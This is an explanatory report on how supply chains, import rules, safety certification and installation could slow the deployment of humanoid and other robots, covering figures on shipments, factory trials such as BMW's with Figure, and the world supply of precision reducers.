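# How regulation, logistics and supply chains could delay the use of capable robots

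## The path from a working demonstration to a robot in use

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is built for workplaces laid out for people. Several companies have shown humanoids carrying boxes, sorting parcels and feeding parts to assembly lines. Putting many of them to work also requires suppliers to make the parts, governments to let parts and finished robots cross their borders, the maker to satisfy safety requirements, and technicians to install and maintain the robots. Any of these steps can delay the robots' use after the engineering has succeeded, and the same is true for factory arms, driverless cars and drones.

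In June 2024 GXO Logistics, an American company that runs warehouses for other firms, announced an early-stage trial with Apptronik, the Texan maker of a humanoid robot called Apollo (GXO, 2024). Apollo is about 1.73 metres tall and can carry about 25 kilograms. It had to go through laboratory tests before it could enter a GXO distribution centre, according to heise online's *Apptronik tests humanoid robot Apollo in the GXO warehouse*. By November 2026 Apollo was working at 96% of the human benchmark in test tasks such as kitting (gathering the items that belong together in one set), according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026).

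Even so, the two companies signed only a letter of intent that month. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) gives the terms: trials in working warehouses from 2027, a first deployment in North America late that year, and up to 1,000 robots over four years, provided that the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. If all goes to plan, the first deployment will come about three and a half years after the first announcement. Regulation and supply don't account for all of that time, because some of it went into improving Apollo, which was a prototype in 2024.

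Suppose GXO wanted a hundred such robots in one building. These are the steps, roughly in order.

| Step | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Precision parts | Suppliers deliver gears, screws and sensors for every joint | Component makers, who choose how much to build and whom to serve first |
| Magnets | Motor makers obtain strong permanent magnets | Magnet producers, and any government that licenses magnet exports |
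| Chips | The robot maker obtains the computers that run the machine | Chip companies, and governments that restrict chip sales |
| Export licence | The maker or supplier gets leave to send controlled goods abroad | The exporting country's government |
| Import authorisation | The robot gains access to the buyer's market | Customs, trade and telecommunications authorities in the buyer's country |
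| Safety certification | The maker shows that the machine meets safety requirements | The maker itself or an outside testing body, under rules that a government sets |
| Operating permit | The operator gets leave to use public streets or airspace | Road, city or aviation authorities |
| Shipping and installation | Carriers deliver the robots and an integrator fits them into the site | The customer, the carrier and the integrator |

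An integrator is a firm that fits robots into a customer's site, equipment and safety arrangements. Not every robot goes through every step. A humanoid made in the United States for an American warehouse needs no export licence, although a foreign part inside it may. It also needs no permit for streets or airspace if it works in a private warehouse.

Installation takes several stages. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit is already in use at GXO, first tests the customer's task at its own facility, then sets Digit up in a non-production area of the customer's building, and then runs a 90-day pilot in normal operations. The site needs a fenced work area with safety interlocks, a 208–240-volt connection for each charging dock, industrial Wi-Fi and a link to the warehouse's software. Agility calls these adjustments minimal, and they probably are compared with installing a new conveyor system.

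GXO and Agility Robotics piloted Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement the following June (GXO, 2024). By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse boxes) at a site in Georgia, according to Agility's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). Yet Agility's investor slides of October 2026 list just three robots at GXO, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out, and GXO's chief executive says the humanoids have not yet earned a return. A poor return gives companies a reason to buy few robots even where regulation and supply are not obstacles.

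### Capability, deployment and friction

A robot's capability is what it has been shown to do, under stated conditions and with stated reliability. *Where autonomy works*, by the research group Epoch AI, rates robot tasks on five levels, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". A humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95% and at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Epoch AI rates this at the middle level, "validated in lab". Stretch, a box-unloading robot from Boston Dynamics, works in warehouses, where roboticists told Epoch AI that its reliability exceeds 99%. Epoch AI cites Stretch as an example of picking and placing varied items, a task it rates at the top level.

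A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day and succeeds 95% of the time leaves fifty failures a day for a person to fix. In *The physical AI deployment gap*, the venture capital firm a16z gives 99.9% as the usual minimum for manufacturing, which would leave one failure a day. Hardware reliability and availability are also persistent bottlenecks, according to *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation that draws on work with five two-legged robot platforms.

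Deployment means robots doing paid or otherwise useful work for users. A robot in a crate, a showroom or a developer's laboratory is not deployed, even if it has been sold. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* similarly distinguishes evidence of success on a task from proof that the system stays valid, safe and accountable when its site or software changes.

Friction is a legal, logistical or supply obstacle that delays or reduces the deployment of a robot already able to do the job. The deployment gap is the difference between how much robots are actually used and how much use their capability and the demand for them would support. a16z uses "deployment gap" more broadly, to include robots that perform well in the laboratory but badly in a warehouse with different lighting. Those robots lack the ability to do the job, so removing friction would not solve their problem.

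Usually several frictions are present at once, and only one of them, the binding constraint, sets the pace. While it holds, easing any other changes nothing. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens, argue in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that safety certification, not capability, is the binding constraint for humanoids working close to people. If the robot works behind a fence, as Agility's do, the binding constraint may be something else. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers, considers technology and cost the primary obstacles for the field as a whole. Both views can be right, since the binding constraint can differ from one job to the next.

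### Measuring the gap in years and in robots

The simplest measure is delay. If capability and demand would have allowed a hundred robots to start work in January 2027, but they start in July 2028, the delay is a year and a half. The other measure is the shortfall on a given date. If buyers could profitably use 10,000 robots and 4,000 are at work, the shortfall is 6,000.

The faster the use of robots would grow, the larger the share of them a given delay removes. Suppose capability and demand would support 1,000 robots in use at the end of 2027, and this number doubles every year to reach 8,000 at the end of 2030. If every robot starts work a year late, only 4,000 will be in use at the end of 2030, half the supported number. In general, if the supported number multiplies by *g* each year, a delay of *d* years reduces the number in use by a share of 1 − *g*^(−*d*). With growth of 10% a year,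 a one-year delay would reduce it by only about 9%.

Now suppose that nothing is late, but the supply of one part allows only 1,000 new robots a year. This limit is a production ceiling, the most robots per year that existing capacity for a given part allows. Actual use at the end of 2030 is again 4,000, so the shortfall is the same. In later years, the late robots stay one year behind, while under the ceiling the 8,000th robot arrives at the end of 2034, four years late. A single year's shortfall is therefore not enough to distinguish a delay from a production ceiling.

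Both measures compare real use with something nobody can observe, and a company's announced target is not a reliable substitute for it. In comments to the US Commerce Department, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014. By 2016 it had 40,000. The shortfall of 960,000 is a deployment gap only if a million robots could have done useful work there, which the announcement did not establish.

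### What a humanoid consists of

A robot's elbow contains an actuator, or integrated joint, which combines a motor, gearing, sensors and electronics in a single unit. Current flowing through the motor's copper coils creates a magnetic field, which pushes against permanent magnets on the rotating part and spins the shaft. Most robot motors use neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, a rare-earth type strong enough to keep the motor small and light.

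A small motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's arm needs to move slowly with much more force. A compact gearbox called a precision reducer makes this conversion. With a ratio of 100 to 1, it slows 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and, because some force is lost to friction, multiplies the turning force by almost a hundred. Some joints need to push in a straight line instead. For these, a maker can use a planetary roller screw, in which small threaded rollers surround a threaded shaft like planets around a sun. As the motor turns the screw, the roller assembly travels along the shaft with great force.

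Force sensors, often at the wrists and ankles, contain a piece of metal that bends very slightly under load. Electronics convert the bending into a reading of how hard the hand is pushing or where the weight rests on the foot. Cameras let the robot see, and a motion sensor detects tilt and movement, as the inner ear does in people. One or more computers in the body process all this and send commands to the joints many times a second. The battery typically holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, according to VerWey's figures, enough to run a one-kilowatt heater for two to four hours.

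VerWey counts 20 to 30 or more actuators in a humanoid, compared with six or seven motors in an industrial arm and two to four drive motors in a wheeled warehouse carrier. A hundred humanoids with 28 joints each would need 2,800 actuators, and a robot missing even one would be unusable. Humanoids also have no standard parts list, so a maker that runs short of one component cannot count on a rival's version fitting its robot.

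### Arms, mobile robots, cars and drones

The rules that apply to a robot depend a good deal on how and where it moves. A fixed industrial arm is the simplest case. It is bolted to the floor, draws power from the wall and repeats a programmed movement, commonly behind a fence. Machinery safety standards are based on the fact that if something goes wrong, a safety system cuts the power and the arm comes to a harmless stop.

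Wheeled mobile robots include automated guided vehicles, which follow a fixed route such as a magnetic strip, and autonomous mobile robots, which map the building and steer around obstacles. They carry loads well but generally cannot pick them up. For example, a self-driving tugger train cannot load or unload itself, according to NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026). Four-legged robots can climb steps and cross rough ground, which suits them to inspection work. A humanoid can take a box off a shelf and walk it to a pallet, but it has to balance the whole time. Ding and colleagues point out that cutting the power, the standard way to make a dangerous machine safe, is itself dangerous with a walking humanoid because the robot falls.

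Driverless cars share public roads with people who never agreed to take part, so road authorities have a say in where and how they run. Drones share the air with other aircraft, and aviation authorities control their flights. Both have a much longer record with permits than humanoids do, which makes them useful comparisons. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's main source of statistics, counts neither as a robot, so its totals exclude both. Location can matter more than the type of machine. For example, a small wheeled robot may need a city's permission to deliver lunch along a pavement but not to carry it across a factory.

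### Which delays add up

Adding up the waiting time at every step overstates the total delay when some steps run at the same time, because those steps together take only as long as the longest one. The months in this table are invented for illustration, and they assume that the maker orders its parts on the day it settles the design.

| Step | Months | Can begin when |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 5 | the maker places its orders |
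| Actuators | 4 | the magnets arrive |
| Chips and computers | 6 | the maker places its orders |
| Final assembly | 2 | the actuators and computers arrive |
| Export and import approvals | 7 | the maker settles the design |
| Safety certification | 10 | the maker settles the design |
| Shipping | 1 | assembly, approvals and certification end |
| Installation | 2 | the robots arrive |
| Pilot | 3 | installation ends |

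The steps add up to 40 months, but the pilot ends after 17 because many of them happen at the same time. Magnets, actuators and assembly take 11 months in sequence, and shipping, installation and the pilot take another six. These steps form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible total time. The computers are not on this path and could arrive three months late without delaying the robots.

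If a government eliminated the five-month wait for magnets, the total would fall only to 16 months, because certification, which takes ten months, would then be the step that holds up shipping. Estimates of how many months a reform would save should therefore account for the step that would hold up shipping next.

In practice, steps planned to run side by side may have to run in sequence. If a safety test exposes a weak joint, the maker may have to redesign it, order new parts and repeat the test. a16z gives another example, in which certifying a robot's learned behaviour takes months and the research has moved on by the time certification ends. A maker could also order parts for a thousand robots before it has approval to sell them, but it may well wait, because it would be left with the parts if approval failed. GXO and Apptronik's plan includes this kind of waiting, since the large rollout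 depends on the results of the trials.

The steps also differ in how often they recur. A maker may need to certify a design only once unless the design changes, but it needs new actuators for every robot and a separate installation for every building. Approvals may therefore cause most of the delay for the first hundred robots, while the supply of parts and installers may cause most of it for the next ten thousand.

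## Counting robots at work and separating friction from missing ability

Estimating the deployment gap starts with knowing how many robots are at work today and what they can do reliably. For humanoids, the most quoted numbers are shipments, meaning robots that makers have sent to customers. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) counted 18,500 in 2025 and about 25,000 in the first half of 2026 (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*).

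Ganglani gives the increase as 26%, but it is 35%, and it compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025. IDC also reports that shipments in the first half of 2026 were 432% higher than in the first half of 2025, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). That implies shipments of about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 13,800 in the second, followed by a rise of about 80% in the first half of 2026.

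Omdia, another research firm, expected a total of only about 13,000 for 2025, TechNode (2026) reported that January. Omdia and IDC both count about 5,200 robots from the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai. Omdia counted 4,200 from AgiBot's rival Unitree, but Unitree announced more than 5,500 (CGTN, 2026). *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026) reports that Omdia has since raised its Unitree figure to over 5,000, which accounts for only a small part of the difference between the totals. A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted nearly 53,000 humanoid and four-legged robots in 2025, of which about 16,400 (31%) were humanoids.

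The same firms give different estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global's numbers come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, and Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own. IDC's company figures come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The last column is total shipments minus those of the two largest makers.

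| Who counted | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total of the three because it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers. Its definition is probably wider. According to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026), it covers machines of human-like or "semi-human" form, typically with a torso, a head and two arms, so a robot on wheels can qualify. IDC also mentions small, cheap humanoids that makers sell online to families.

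Two Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. One, an alliance, counts over 30,000 humanoids from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The other, a committee, puts China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The choice of count can therefore change an estimate's starting point by a factor of two.

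### Why China's share is both 82% and 95%

In August 2026 China accounted for 82% of global humanoid shipments, according to IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). In October, Ganglani cited IDC for a share of about 95%. IDC had already put Chinese makers at 95% for 2025 in April, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), so the 13-point difference is not a gain China made between August and October.

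According to IDC's September figures, Chinese makers shipped 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. IDC's 82% is probably an earlier estimate of the customers' share, but IDC doesn't say so, and it gives the number while discussing American dependence on Chinese parts, where a reader would expect the makers' share. The two are easy to confuse. For example, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes the customers' share as robots that China shipped. Smart Analytics Global reports the two shares separately, with over 97% for Chinese makers and over 85% for Chinese customers.

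According to IDC, Chinese makers shipped about 23,750 humanoids in the half-year and Chinese customers bought about 19,500, so at least 4,250 Chinese robots went abroad. Makers in all other countries shipped about 1,250 in total. Chinese makers' share of shipments is the relevant figure for judging how much a Chinese export rule or an American import rule could disrupt supply, but Chinese customers' share of purchases is a better guide to where the robots are.

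### Who buys humanoids

Most humanoids are not bought for factory work. In the first half of 2026, 69% of the robots in IDC's count went to research and education, performances and displays, or government data-collection centres, where robots produce training data for AI models. That share was down from 83.8% in 2025. Shipments for all other uses rose from about 3,000 in all of 2025 to about 7,750 in the first half of 2026, but these include robots for shops, tourism and homes.

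Counterpoint Research gives a finer breakdown of shipments in the first half of 2026. Entertainment, performance, research and data production together accounted for over 60%, and service and guidance for about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined.

By contrast, Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", according to TechNode (2026). Both breakdowns could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts robots for hire as commercial. AgiBot's X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. A robot rented to dance is deployed, since it does paid work, but its success doesn't show that a humanoid can do a factory job. Many of the robots are also small. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according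 to CGTN.

Average prices combine robots of different sizes, so they are a poor guide to what a factory would pay. IDC's average fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. But Tarre's figures for the whole of 2025, $440 million for about 18,000 robots, work out at roughly $24,000 each, so the average must have dipped and then risen.

Fewer humanoids are doing productive work in factories and warehouses than the 4,000 that Counterpoint's shares imply for the half-year, perhaps far fewer, because some of those robots are in trials. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, said in August 2026 that humanoids were largely confined to research, development and pilots. Even a commercial deployment can be tiny, as with Agility's three robots at GXO. Older types of robot are far more common. Amazon reports a million robots in its operations,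 and Chinese factories install nearly 290,000 industrial robots a year, according to VerWey.

### What humanoids can do reliably

One of the longest factory trials took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's humanoid robot, Figure 02, picked sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. The humanoid had to load the parts within 37 seconds and finish the whole cycle in 84 seconds, with a 99% success rate per shift, according to Assembly Magazine. The two companies also tracked how often a person had to intervene.

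The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. That is about 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift. If the 99% target applies to each part, it allows about seven failures a shift, ten times as many as at 99.9%, which a16z calls the usual minimum for manufacturing.

BMW Group describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday within a ten-month period. One robot on that schedule for the full ten months would have run more than 2,100 hours, so 1,250 hours is less than 60% of that total. The gap is partly because Figure first tested the robots at the plant and moved to full operation about four months later.

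BMW was satisfied enough to continue, but its next step at Spartanburg is another test. In June 2026 it announced that the newer Figure 03 would work on logistics sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW wants to find out whether humanoids can handle more complex logistics during live production, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*.

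Some of the best results of 2026 come from Chinese companies, and most are for a single task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the sewing technology company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but only for one product category and type of fabric. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid reached 98% on some tasks in the company's car factory after four months of improvements.

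The most impressive figure comes from Xinhua, which reported that PIABOT Robotics' G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. If errors happen independently and at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.13%, so the G2 may already meet a16z's threshold on that task.

Eight hours is too short to rule out an average of one error every 2.7 hours, though, because a robot that unreliable would still get through an eight-hour shift without error about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot averages at least 40 hours between failures would take about 120 hours without a failure. PIABOT also chose which trial to publicise.

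The evidence on speed is mixed. A G2 tapping holes in seat-belt parts took as little as 12.9 seconds per part, compared with about 18 for a worker. That is 28% less time, but it compares the robot's best time with the worker's usual one. People were still generally faster than walking factory robots in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids do individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people.

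Robots perform much worse in new surroundings. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 AI model in 30 homes the robots had not seen before, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Few households would pay for a robot that fails at almost half of its chores, so a humanoid that is nearly ready for one workstation can still be years from ready for a home.

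### Does friction matter yet?

These results support an objection to the idea of a deployment gap. Humanoids may be rare in factories because they are unreliable or cost more than they save, in which case faster permits and more parts would change little. VerWey wrote in February 2026 that humanoids rarely outperform people in warehouses, and that robots do best at a single task and fail when they have to adapt. Demand can be weak even for mature machines. Worldwide installations of industrial robots fell between 2023 and 2024, despite widespread worry about labour shortages.

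Government money may also make demand look stronger than it is. Data-collection centres are important customers. Xinhua reports that two Chinese state bodies have started a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Such purchases don't show that a robot pays for itself.

The American import rule of July 2026 also supports the objection. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, which bars them from sale. Yet Lian Jye Su, Omdia's chief analyst for humanoids, expects the overall effect on Chinese makers to be "minimal", according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*. Most of these makers had not yet entered the American market, according to Automation World's *Ban The Robots, Hurt The Robotics Industry*. However, many companies had expected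 such restrictions, and that expectation may have kept some of them away before the rule existed.

The objection is probably right for most factory jobs in 2026, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because friction starts to matter as ability improves. Suppose suppliers can make parts for 10,000 robots a year, and the robots are good enough that buyers want 4,000. The limit on parts has no effect. If better software raises demand to 20,000, the same supply leaves half the orders unfilled. An obstacle that has no effect today can become the main limit on robot use within a year or two if ability improves faster than suppliers can build factories and governments can revise rules.

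Some rules already hinder companies that want to use robots. The chipmaker Intel uses wheeled robots called automated guided vehicles in its factories. Ganglani reports that Intel told the FCC these robots were essential to making chips in the United States and had no domestic alternative, and that in October 2026 the FCC granted a one-year waiver so Intel could keep updating and maintaining some of them. Intel already relied on these machines, so neither ability nor price was the problem. This is good evidence of friction for wheeled robots, but it doesn't settle whether friction is holding back humanoids, though IDC expects the rule to hit them hardest, with American revenue 58% below its earlier forecast by 2030.

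### A test for telling the causes apart

Friction, missing ability and weak demand should each leave a different pattern. To help tell them apart, an analyst can compare sales of the same robot model in countries with different rules, check for unfilled orders and long waits, and see whether use rises after a government lifts a rule or a shortage ends.

| Cause | Same model in several countries | Orders and waiting times | After the rule or shortage ends |
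|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability or poor return | Few at work anywhere | Small trial orders, short waits | Little change |
| Shortage of a part | Few anywhere | Orders pile up and waits lengthen | Shipments rise everywhere |
| National rule | Few in one country only | Buyers there seek waivers or buy older, permitted models | Use rises in that country |

None of the comparisons is conclusive alone. Countries differ in wages and subsidies as well as in rules, and buyers who expect a shortage may order more robots than they need. The evidence is stronger when all three comparisons support the same conclusion.

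Customers outside China bought only about 5,500 of the 25,000 humanoids that IDC counted in the first half of 2026. The FCC's rule can't have held back foreign sales of Chinese humanoids in that period, because it took effect on July 28. The small foreign share doesn't prove that the robots lack ability either, because Chinese government purchases raise domestic sales.

Orders for robots exceeded deliveries, which suggests a shortage, but makers could have cleared the backlog in about four months at the pace of early 2026. By IDC's estimate, cumulative orders had passed 35,000 by the end of 2025, while makers shipped about 18,000 that year, according to Tarre. That leaves at most about 17,000 robots outstanding. Unitree also said that its orders exceeded its deliveries. The backlog may have been smaller if the order total includes loose agreements like the one between GXO and Apptronik.

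The leading makers then expanded their capacity, according to IT之家, and shipments rose by about 80% in half a year, which also fits a shortage. Limited production therefore probably delayed buyers in 2025, by months rather than years. But more than two-thirds of the robots shipped in early 2026 still went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data-collection centres, so most of the waiting customers were probably of that kind. Missing ability and unproven returns explain more of the delay in using robots for factory work. BMW had humanoids in its plant for most of a year and still chose to run another test before using them widely.

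The American rule will soon allow a clearer comparison between American and European sales, because makers can still sell Americans the models that the FCC authorised before July 28. If Europeans switch to a new Unitree model while Americans keep buying the old one, the rule is the likely reason. If both models sell poorly in both places, something else is limiting sales.

A proper test would require data that hardly anyone publishes, such as order dates, promised delivery dates, cancellations and the hours each robot works. CSET's *RFI Response*, submitted to the Commerce Department, calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components. Most sales are between businesses, which see no reason to disclose how many robots they use or which parts go into them. Companies also categorize robots differently; some count warehouse robots as industrial robots. Outsiders can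 rarely check the numbers without visiting the sites.

VerWey adds that no robust datasets exist on supply, demand or intensity of use by country, industry and factory, which gives a few data providers disproportionate influence. In February 2026 his primer put total humanoid shipments in the hundreds, although IDC had already counted about 18,000 for 2025. Even an accurate shipment count would overstate the number of robots at work, because it doesn't fall when a company withdraws its robots, as Figure did with the Figure 02 after 11 months at BMW.

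## Getting precision parts and building the factories

Factories have few humanoid robots today mainly because the robots lack needed abilities and haven't been shown to be worth their cost. But parts could become the limit if buyers began to want hundreds of thousands of robots a year. The production ceiling for a part is the number of robots that its supply allows each year. It is calculated by subtracting what other industries will keep buying from the world's yearly output of the part, then dividing what is left by the number each robot needs. Parts would limit production once demand exceeded the lowest of these ceilings.

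*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how many humanoids the world output of each main component could supply. It uses a parts list for a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. Most parts are plentiful. For example, manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Precision reducers, the gearboxes in the joints, set the lowest ceilings on production.

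| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids per year | Ceiling, four-legged robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave (harmonic) | Wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |

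Denain and Rivière give the counts of 6 and 4, and the 12 follows from their other figures. The ceilings for humanoids and four-legged robots can't both be reached at once, because both kinds of robot use the same planetary gearboxes. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run short later, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, followed by planetary roller screws at 1.5 million and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

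These ceilings assume that the whole world supply goes to robots of one kind, and Denain and Rivière acknowledge that the real limits are lower. The difference could be large. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, which at six joints each would have needed about 3.4 million reducers. If other users kept 80% of the cycloidal reducers, a type common in heavy arms, the remaining 400,000 would be enough for 100,000 humanoids a year, only twice the yearly rate at which makers shipped humanoids in early 2026.

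The estimate for strain wave gears may also be too high. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese market leader, has capacity for 3.47 million units in 2026, according to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). Humanoid Guide (2026), a trade publisher, says the company has half the market. If that is half of all units, world capacity is about 7 million and the ceiling is about 580,000 humanoids rather than a million. If it is half of sales by value, world capacity is probably higher, because Chinese strain wave gears are cheaper.

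Better hands would further reduce the number of robots that could be built. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, though Denain and Rivière give a figure of about 50 per hand. If each of those 50 needed its own strain wave gear, 12 million gears would be enough for only about 190,000 robots. But many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't require such hands, and better software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do quite precise work.

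### When reducers could become the limit

How soon production reaches the ceiling depends on how fast it grows. Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output and the doubling time implied by growth since 2022.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
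| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

They don't trust the humanoid trend, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. In their main scenario, growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027.

Chinese factories also made 44.4% more robot reducers in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 王 (2026) in *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发*. At that rate, output doubles in just under two years, which fits Denain and Rivière's view that doubling present output by 2028 and quadrupling it by 2030 are reasonable minimums.

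The next table combines the two trends. It starts from 50,000 humanoids a year in spring 2026 and assumes that the supply of reducers for humanoids grows by 44% a year.

| Humanoids that today's reducers could support | Limit reached if production doubles every 6 months | Limit reached if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 a year | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 100,000 a year | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |

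The share of reducers that goes to other industries therefore matters about as much as the growth of humanoids. Morgan Stanley forecasts that annual humanoid shipments in China alone will reach 446,000, close to the higher starting ceiling (reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026).

There is little sign of a general shortage yet. According to *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (Global Times, 2026), China's market for harmonic reducers should grow from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026. That 26% growth is well below the 44% growth in the number of robot reducers. The two figures cover different groups of products, but together they suggest that prices are falling, whereas a shortage would normally raise them. Individual suppliers are still profiting from the demand. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports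 that Apex Dynamics, a Taiwanese maker of planetary reducers, had double-digit profit growth in the first half of 2026.

### Do reducers limit Western makers?

Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argue that precision reducers are not a bottleneck for the Western robotics supply chain. Their claim is compatible with Epoch AI's study, in which Denain and Rivière compare world output of reducers with the number that would be needed if the world built hundreds of thousands of humanoids. Alden and Michael are writing only about the West, where makers build very few humanoids.

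Makers outside China shipped about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. At that pace, and with 22 reducers in each robot, they would need about 55,000 reducers a year, less than 2% of what Harmonic Drive Systems alone can make. They would have to build more than 150,000 humanoids a year to use all of that company's capacity.

For an American company, depending on Japan for reducers also carries much less political risk than depending on China. Humanoid Guide credits another Japanese company, Nabtesco, with 65% of the market for RV reducers, a type of cycloidal reducer. IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers* lists precision reducers as the industry's first chokepoint and names Japan as the country in control.

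Western and Chinese humanoids also differ in design. According to Alden, Western humanoids tend to use harmonic drives with a high gear ratio, the type with the highest ceiling in Epoch AI's table. Chinese makers tend to use "quasi-direct drives", which pair a large, strong motor with very little gearing and so avoid expensive precision reducers. A humanoid built this way needs fewer reducers than Epoch AI's parts list assumes, so the ceiling of 500,000 does not apply to every design.

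Alden and Michael are probably right at the current scale of Western production. At several hundred thousand robots a year, they would be right only if suppliers had already built new plants, because Western robot makers would be competing with Chinese makers and the rest of industry for the same gears.

### Why gears, screws and force sensors are slow to scale

A strain wave gear has a thin, flexible steel ring with teeth on the outside that sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the flexible ring, which pushes the flexible ring's teeth into the rigid ring's at two opposite points. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid one 202, a full turn of the motor moves the output by two teeth, so the ratio is 100 to 1. Industrial robots commonly use ratios from 100 to 300, according to AGMA (2025), the American gear makers' association, and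 the gears have almost no play between the teeth.

At 3,000 revolutions a minute, the plug bends the ring 6,000 times a minute, so a small flaw in the steel or tooth shape can ruin the gear. Coral Capital's *If The US Wants Robots, They Need Japan* (2026) attributes Japan's lead to decades of know-how and argues that gears are much harder to copy than solar panels, whose main input is a commodity. Coral Capital is a venture investor with an interest in Japanese industry, but McKinsey also cites the need for dedicated tooling, precise measuring equipment and long qualification, in which customers test samples for wear and consistency before accepting a new supplier.

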